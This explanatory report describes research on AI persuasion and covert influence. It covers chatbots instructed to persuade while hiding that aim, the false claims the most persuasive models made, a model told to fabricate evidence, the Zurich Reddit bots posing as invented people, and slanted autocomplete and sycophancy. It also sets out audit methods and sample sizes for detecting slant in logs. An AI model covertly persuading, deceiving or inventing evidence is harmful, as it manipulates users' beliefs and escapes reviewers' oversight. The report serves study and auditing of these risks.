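Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, such as that the UK should reduce immigration so that public services can meet demand. They then chatted with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to persuade them to agree and to hide this aim. Afterwards, they rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 statements, balanced between left and right, and lasted nine minutes on average.

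The control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points on the 100-point scale. A typical conversation had an effect of about 9 points. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions:

| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's main training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
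| A later version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different post-training | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| The same, with commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |

Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after the main stage, mattered more than model size. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Personalisation, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Instructions to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing, worked less well than the basic instruction.

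The conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive combined these methods and had an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed with the statement.

Someone reading individual chats could not notice the smaller differences. If the final ratings of people with the same initial view have a standard deviation of 20 points, a researcher would need about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, and about 34,000 in each for an effect of 0.43 points.

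### Counting and checking the claims

The researchers used the transcripts to study why some conversations were more persuasive. They had GPT-4o list every checkable claim in the persuading models' messages, skipping common knowledge and adding any missing context, such as the country or year, so that each claim made sense by itself. This produced 466,769 claims. Another version of GPT-4o then searched the web and rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate.

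Two professional fact-checkers repeated both steps on 198 messages. Their results correlated strongly with the software's, at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. However, one version of GPT-4o had written all 198 messages, so the test provides little evidence of the software's accuracy on other models' messages. GPT-4o was also judging its own writing in this test, much as Claude was in the disempowerment study.

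Conversations with more claims were more persuasive on average. The instruction to use facts produced both the most claims and the largest effect, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more attitude change. The correlation was 0.77, but its 95% interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because the researchers compared only eight averages, one for each set of instructions. A reviewer can't use the 0.30 figure to conclude that ten more claims in a single chat moved its reader by three points.

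The most persuasive models also made more false claims. The later GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and 62% of them were accurate. When given other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. A fact-checker would therefore find roughly ten false claims in a typical conversation where the model was told to use facts, and about two where it was given other instructions.

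The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model may run out of reliable facts and then use weaker material. A reviewer who looked only for false claims could therefore miss an accurate chatbot that persuades people with a large number of claims.

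It is less certain that the number of claims is itself the cause, because the instruction to use facts also included citing studies, using analogies and answering common misconceptions. Any of these could have helped.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

In a follow-up project, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, was first released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

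In the first three experiments, participants chatted by text about one of ten British policy proposals. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so the comparison allowed for any effect of simply having a conversation. The results, in points on the 100-point scale, were:

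| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the proposals, spent an average of about eight hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. But they took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

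The limit also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so accuracy didn't seem to make a claim more persuasive.

These results support the explanation from the 2025 study, but don't settle it. The limit changed the length, the speed and the number of claims at once. The coached debaters also matched the slower AI while making fewer than five claims per conversation, compared with its 12, so they must have done something else that worked.

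The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. On average, participants gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking to Claude, and 6.6 pence more after talking to a fundraiser.

### What a reader of the transcripts would have missed

A reviewer with only the transcripts could have identified the arguments and stories in each conversation, counted the claims and checked them against outside sources. The reviewer would probably have guessed that a conversation partner who kept arguing for one policy was trying to persuade. But the transcripts couldn't have proved that the partner was told to hide this aim, because that instruction was in the system prompt.

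In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up", so participants' complaints would not have led the reviewer to the false claims. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with accurate ones.

The researchers needed the control group to measure how much the chats persuaded people. They could not have measured this from the transcripts, because a participant who writes "good point" may only be polite, and one who argues to the end may still give a different rating afterwards. Comparing ratings from before and after the chat isn't enough either, because people often answer the same question a little differently the second time, even when nothing has persuaded them.

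Measuring how long the effect lasted required a later survey. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations they could follow up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also become undetectable within five months.

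A company that judged its chatbot only by the first survey would therefore greatly overestimate the lasting effect of one conversation. But people may talk to a chatbot many times, and neither study tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

### Predicting persuasion from the text

A reviewer without a control group might still be able to recognise persuasive messages by reading them, and the 2025 study provides some evidence that a program can. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations and their measured outcomes to predict, from an unfinished conversation, how much the participant's view would change. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the trained model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

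Using the predictions to choose replies increased the effect of the open models by 2.32 points. Worthless predictions would have done no better than choosing at random. The gain was smaller with commercial models, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar to offer much choice.

A reviewer needs to compare two finished conversations with different people and decide which one changed a mind, which is harder than the model's task of choosing the better of several replies to the same person. The model also learned from outcomes that the researchers had measured. A bank with a million mortgage chats has no such outcomes to train on unless it runs its own experiment.

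*Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (Apel, Erev and colleagues, 2020) studied a game in which an expert sends written reviews to influence another player's decisions. Models could predict the player's later decisions from the earlier rounds, and features of the text helped. But the earlier rounds also include the player's own behaviour, which a reviewer of a single answer wouldn't have.

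People seem to be poor at such predictions. According to *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), ordinary people predict most kinds of behaviour little better than chance, and experts do about as well. The paper's own evidence comes from one company's advertising. It treats marketers' spending on an advertisement as a sign of their confidence in it, and finds that spending correlates only weakly with measures of performance (0.04 to 0.21). The paper calls these correlations insignificant, which its own table contradicts. Budgets also depend on much besides confidence, and advertisements differ from political conversations.

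The coached debaters had better information than any ordinary reviewer. They could see how far each of their past conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours with this material, they made 54% more claims, but their effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. They may still have learned from the transcripts, since knowing what works may be easier than doing it at human speed.

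Other features of the text have accounted for persuasion less well than the number of claims. Google DeepMind's count of manipulative cues predicted changes of opinion poorly. In the 2026 study, emphatic wording didn't explain why the AI was more persuasive than people, since the AI used less of it. Neither project isolated the effect of how claims were framed, which experiments with slanted writing suggestions test more directly.

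Outsiders can't easily look for better signs in the same material. The 2025 team withheld its raw conversations to protect privacy. The 2026 team published 24 examples and kept the rest, partly because anyone, including propagandists, could use transcripts labelled with their effects, the data that would help reviewers most, to train a more persuasive AI.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Participants in these trials had agreed to take part in research, but researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They chose Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025).

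The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) notes that the researchers reviewed the AI's comments before posting them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that there were more than a thousand comments, and that in some the AI posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate program searched users' profiles so that the AI could tailor its replies.

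Every comment was public, but the forum's moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers told them. A reviewer couldn't have proved from the text of a comment that the trauma counsellor who supposedly wrote it didn't exist. They would have needed to know who ran the account. With a list of which accounts belonged together, they could also have compared the accounts' life stories, but only the researchers had that list.

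The researchers measured success by the awards that forum users can give to comments that change their minds. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, a draft of the results suggests that the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's comments.

That number isn't comparable with the point scores in the other trials. Awards are public, and most readers who change their minds may never give one. The person who posted the opinion has also asked for counterarguments, so they may be easier to persuade than most people. Human comments on a forum include jokes and one-line replies, so beating their average is much easier than beating a debater competing for a prize. As of late April 2025, the results were still an unpublished first draft.

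The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the experiment. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email in which they said the topic mattered so much to society that such a study was crucial, "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They also said they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" and rejected the argument that nobody had done such a study before. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. Its top lawyer, Ben Lee, condemned the project on moral and legal grounds, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction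 Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The best argument for secrecy is that it makes the experiment more realistic, since paid participants have a reason to keep reading and real propagandists don't announce themselves. But participants in the 2026 trial consented to take part without knowing whether their partner was an AI. The trial's paper also cites evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive, which weakens the case for hiding the source. A label would have undermined the invented life stories, but those are the hardest part of the experiment to defend.

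## Writing assistants that favour one side

A writing assistant can influence its users just by offering to finish their sentences, whereas the chatbots in the political trials argued with people. Each suggestion is short and the user can ignore it, so the log of an assistant that favoured one side would be full of fragments that look harmless.

### An assistant with an opinion about social media

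In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in reply to a post on an imitation Reddit page. The researchers randomly assigned 507 to write without help, 508 to use an assistant set to argue that social media is good, and 491 to use one set to argue that it is bad.

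The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. When a participant paused, a continuation of the sentence appeared about 1.5 seconds later. The participant could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing. The software gave the model a hidden instruction about which side to explain. It repeated the instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, because otherwise the model tended to go along with anyone who argued strongly for the opposite view.

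Another 500 people judged the opinions in the replies. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad and 28% that it is good. With the favourable assistant, participants were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had an almost equal effect in the other direction. These figures come from a logistic regression, which usually gives odds ratios. If 2.04 is an odds ratio, favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, rather than to the 57% that a ratio of probabilities would imply.

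Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the assistant's words, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant. The shift was largest among people who finished quickly, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

After the task, the researchers surveyed participants' own opinions. In the control group, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Each assistant shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. The written text shifted by about 0.5, so some of what people wrote didn't carry over into the opinions they gave afterwards.

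Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced. Most people in each group didn't think the assistant had influenced their argument.

The experiment used a strongly slanted assistant and a single topic, and participants took the survey soon after writing. The results therefore show that such an assistant can shift opinions, but not how much ordinary assistants shift them or how long the shift lasts.

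### Ideas that writers saw but didn't accept

Jakesch and colleagues logged every keystroke and every suggestion, including the suggestions participants rejected. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) used 1,291 of the logged writing sessions to trace how the assistant's ideas reached the final text. The researchers sorted the suggestions and the writing into 20 topics.

The critical assistant often suggested text about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and its users wrote more about those topics than the control group did. Users of the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. Seeing a suggestion on a topic strongly predicted writing about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had accepted. This link may partly run the other way, since someone already writing about bullying will get more suggestions about it. The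 comparisons between groups avoid this problem because participants were assigned at random.

Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar assistant, replaying their sessions during the interviews. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another disagreed with the favourable suggestions and wrote against them, so the assistant still influenced the choice of topic. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered.

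### Biased autocomplete and warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, Bhat and two of their co-authors, later ran two more trials of biased autocomplete, with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) gives the main results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In one trial, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some received suggestions in favour of the tests from a writing assistant, and their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable than the control group's on a five-point scale. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. This had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't seem to explain the whole shift.

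About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and the researchers found a shift in their views too. Because these people chose to accept nothing, they may differ from the control group in other ways. But people who reject every pro-testing suggestion are more likely to oppose testing, which would make a shift towards the assistant's view harder to find.

The other trial covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, so they could see how far each person's views moved. The views of people who used the biased assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's didn't move.

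Some participants in this trial read a warning about the bias before they wrote, and others learned of it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift.

Warnings also did little to reduce a different kind of influence, sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts in their lives with a chatbot. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

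These results matter for anyone who relies on users to report a slant, because many users won't notice it and those who do may be influenced anyway.

### Biased chatbots and a city budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team, tested whether a biased chatbot affects people's decisions as well as their opinions. The researchers recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the US and randomly gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants didn't know that the chatbot might be biased.

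In the opinion task, participants discussed little-known political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the budget task, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot, and then gave a final budget.

Participants tended to move towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own party's. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised services for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The average conversation contained only about five exchanges.

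When asked directly, 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot said it was biased. Without the corresponding figure for users of the neutral chatbot, it is hard to know how many had really noticed the bias. The chatbot's influence did not differ significantly between people who recognised the bias and those who didn't, but the sample was so small that the researchers could easily have missed a difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most showed somewhat smaller shifts in a few of the comparisons, which is weak evidence that education would help.

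### Can a reviewer see influence in a single output?

The experiments suggest an argument against the usual way of reviewing logs:

- Each suggestion is acceptable by itself.
- The influence lies in the pattern across suggestions.
- A reviewer who judges one output at a time therefore passes them all.

Suppose a town is consulting its residents about a bypass, and many of them write their comments with the same assistant. The assistant might suggest "The bypass would take lorries out of the high street" or "The bypass would cut through the water meadows". Both are accurate, and no reasonable rule would forbid either. A rule requiring every suggestion to be balanced would block nearly all of them, because one sentence can rarely present both sides.

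Not every slanted output is acceptable, however. Some suggestions contain false claims, which a fact-checker could catch individually. Fisher and colleagues' chatbots wrote whole replies that openly favoured one side, so a reviewer might reject many of them. The claim that each output is acceptable fits short, accurate suggestions best.

The assistant influences each resident through the suggestions it gives them, not those it gives their neighbours. Each participant in the experiments saw only their own screen, and that was enough to shift their opinion. Even one suggestion could change someone's mind, but it wouldn't show that the assistant favours one side. That evidence, like the effect on the town as a whole, lies in the pattern of suggestions.

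There is good evidence that people who check texts one at a time approve most of them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each paragraph, with no instruction to favour a side, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version, with any edits, to their own.

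Separate readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, consistently rated writers as more extreme (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8 points) when they read the AI versions. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, a pop-up warning about such changes had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the text or preferred it.

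The writers knew their own opinions better than any outside reviewer could, yet they approved texts that, on average, misrepresented those opinions. Still, a reviewer might remember earlier outputs and notice that the high street comes up more often than the meadows. The argument holds fully only if the reviewer judges each output alone and has no other information.

### What aggregates can and can't reveal

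One reply is to give reviewers aggregates, such as the share of suggestions that favour the bypass. This answers the argument as stated, because if 70% of 10,000 suggestions favour the bypass, a reviewer can see the imbalance.

However, the result of an audit can depend on what is counted. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the budget conversations for persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, and for framing, meaning which aspects of the budget the chatbot emphasised. The three versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly in their persuasion techniques, though the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.07). The differences in framing were large. For example, the conservative chatbot talked more about security. A reviewer who saw only the count of techniques might have cleared a chatbot that was changing people's budgets.

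An average can also hide a change that affects both sides. If AI makes supporters of the bypass sound more strongly in favour and opponents more strongly against, the average position may stay the same while the debate becomes more extreme.

The users also affect the totals. If most residents already support the bypass and ask for help saying so, most of the assistant's output will favour it. To find out what the assistant adds, an auditor has to vary the assistant or its input while keeping everything else the same.

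### Changing one detail in a logged prompt

In a paired-prompt audit, the auditor takes real prompts from the log, changes one detail in each, and runs both versions. For example, the auditor could change "I run a shop on the high street" to "I run a farm by the meadows" in 2,000 requests for a neutral summary of the plan. If the summaries for shopkeepers describe the plan more favourably, the assistant is adapting its summaries to the user. The same method could test the translated CVs in the recruitment example.

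To repeat the prompts under the original conditions, the auditor needs the same records as for reconstructing a single answer. The log must also contain the detail the auditor wants to change, which de-identification may have removed. The auditor should run each version several times.

For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected writing requests from five sets of real chatbot conversations and replaced the subject of each with a blank, keeping even the spelling mistakes. They combined the resulting 3,916 templates with 212 political issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative form, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad".

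Models didn't always argue both sides of an issue equally readily when asked. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote positive texts on request for 167 of the 212 issues and negative texts for 197. The more positive its default texts on an issue were, the harder it was to get purely negative ones.

Changing details about the user can't detect a slant that is the same for everyone. If the assistant praises a bypass equally to shopkeepers and farmers, its summaries for the two groups will match. Asking the assistant to argue each side in turn has a different weakness. The evidence for the two sides may not be equally strong, so a difference between the responses isn't always a fault.

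### Comparing models on the same prompts

An auditor can also send logged prompts to several models. The log then needs to contain only the prompts and any context the other models need, but the auditor needs permission to share this material with other companies. If one model praises the bypass far more often than the rest, the auditor has a reason to investigate that model.

This works only if the models have different slants, and the evidence suggests that they mostly share the same ones. In late 2024, Röttger and colleagues ran the IssueBench tests on eight models from four families and measured how far apart each pair's positions were, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Averaged across the issues, the least similar pair scored only 0.02. The clearest exceptions concerned Chinese politics, where Qwen, a Chinese model, was more favourable or neutral than the others. In the 2026 writing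 study, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT also distorted readers' impressions in the same directions.

A comparison between models can therefore identify an outlier, but agreement is weak evidence that none of them has a slant.

### Withholding the assistant at random

The auditor can test whether the assistant influenced anyone by randomly withholding it from some users and comparing what the two groups write or believe, as Jakesch and colleagues did. Rerunning prompts or comparing models doesn't show this. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes a similar experiment with search results. Some people saw AI summaries that emphasised either benefits or harms, and a control group saw no summary. People who saw a summary ended up closer to its position, and summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle. A useful log would therefore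 also record where each output appeared on the screen.

The log must record each user's group and what people in the control group wrote, even though the assistant produced nothing for them. The auditor should compare everyone in the two groups, including those who rejected all the suggestions. In the social media experiment, people who agreed with the assistant accepted more of its text, so comparing heavy and light users would confuse the assistant's influence with users' prior agreement.

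Comparing people who have the assistant with people who don't measures the effect of the whole tool. If those with the assistant write more confidently, the cause may be AI assistance in general rather than a slant towards one side. Adding a third group whose assistant has different instructions helps to separate the two. The 2023 experiment used a favourable and a critical assistant for this purpose.

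Companies already withhold features from randomly chosen users in ordinary product tests, such as the A/B test before OpenAI's GPT-4o update. To measure influence, they would need to ask about beliefs instead of satisfaction, with users' consent. A test needs roughly 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the opinion shifts in the social media experiment. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about 39,000 people per group, which only a company with many users could manage.

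### Suggestions rejected and options left out

Many writing tools could save only the finished text, but the accepted suggestions in it may look balanced even when the full set shown to users was not. Suppose an assistant shows residents 600 suggestions in favour of the bypass and 400 against it. If residents accept 30% of the favourable suggestions and 45% of the others, they accept 180 of each. A log of accepted text would then show an even split, although most of the suggestions residents saw favoured the bypass. The autocomplete trials suggest that merely seeing suggestions can influence people.

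Some systems generate several candidate suggestions and use another program to choose which one to show. If the candidates are balanced but the program usually chooses those in favour of the bypass, a log of the suggestions shown would reveal the slant but not its source. To find the source, the auditor also needs the rejected candidates, their scores and a record of anything that a filter blocked.

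An auditor can check for missing arguments by rerunning the prompts and comparing the results with an outside list, such as a town's own report on a bypass, since no log can list everything a model might have written. If the report discusses flooding and none of 200 reruns mentions it, the assistant probably mentions flooding less than 1.5% of the time for that prompt. Whether it should mention flooding more often is a matter of judgement.

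The three audits need different records:

| Audit | What the log must contain | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change one detail in each prompt | Full prompts and context, system prompt, model version, settings | A slant that is the same for every user |
| Run the prompts on several models | Prompts and context that the auditor may share | A slant that all the models have |
| Withhold the assistant at random | Each user's group, everything shown, and what both groups wrote or chose | Effects that appear after the test ends |

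### How many outputs an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an update raised the share of suggestions favouring the bypass from 50% to 53%. Reading 100 suggestions wouldn't be enough, because a balanced assistant would produce 53 or more favourable ones by chance about 31% of the time.

For two groups with true shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of outputs needed in each is approximately:

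*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With shares of 0.50 and 0.53, the first factor is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.4991 and the squared difference is 0.0009. The result is about 4,350 outputs per group, or 8,700 in total. A person reading one output per minute would need 145 hours to read them all.

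Smaller gaps take far more outputs to detect. Detecting the ten-point gap in the earlier mortgage example takes about 400 outputs per group, while detecting a shift from 50% to 51% takes about 39,200.

The formula applies only to independent outputs, but suggestions within one session tend to resemble each other because they respond to the same text. If each session contributes ten suggestions with a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the auditor needs 2.8 times as many suggestions, or about 12,200 per group. Labelling errors also raise the number needed. If a classifier mislabels 10% of suggestions on each side, the apparent gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, and the auditor needs about 6,800 suggestions per group even when outputs are independent.

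Paired prompts can reduce the number of outputs needed. If the two versions of a prompt get different labels in only a fifth of pairs, about 1,740 pairs (3,480 outputs) are enough to detect a three-point gap, compared with 8,700 outputs without pairing.

### Neutral compared with what?

An auditor can show that the share of favourable suggestions rose from 50% to 53% without deciding what share would be neutral. But the auditor needs a neutral baseline to say that the assistant favours one side, and there is no agreement on which baseline to use.

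Giving both sides equal space is the simplest answer, and it suits disputes that depend mainly on values. It works badly when the evidence is lopsided or nearly everyone agrees. Röttger and colleagues point out in *IssueBench* that few people would want a model to be neutral about racism or domestic violence.

**What people write without help** can serve as a baseline, measured with a control group. In the social media experiment, unaided participants wrote more critical sentences than favourable ones, so an assistant that produced equal numbers of both might have pulled them towards a more favourable view. But this baseline depends on who takes part, and using it means treating people's existing oversights as correct.

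Using **public opinion** as the standard has a democratic appeal, but the auditor has to choose which public to use, and a majority can be wrong about facts. On 20 issues, the models in the IssueBench tests were much closer to US Democratic voters than to Republicans. On ten of those issues, the models were more extreme than either party's voters. The voters were volunteers on a website.

Perhaps the best standard for a tool that helps people express themselves is whether its output matches the writer's own view. By that standard, the paragraphs that made writers seem more extreme are a problem, whichever side they were on. But for a tool that answers questions, the same standard would reward agreeing with users' mistakes.

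A model that avoids taking sides can still influence people. Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a political test. But on topics that liberals usually support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, and the liberal version had no measurable effect beyond that.

The choice of baseline can reverse an audit's result. Suppose 45% of an assistant's suggestions favour a proposed bypass, 40% of the sentences residents write unaided favour it, and 45% of residents support it in a poll. The assistant is biased against the bypass if the baseline is equal space for both sides, biased towards it if the baseline is unaided writing, and in line with public opinion if the baseline is the poll. An auditor who chose the baseline after seeing the results could reach any of these conclusions, so it is better to choose it before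 counting and to publish the results for the other baselines too.
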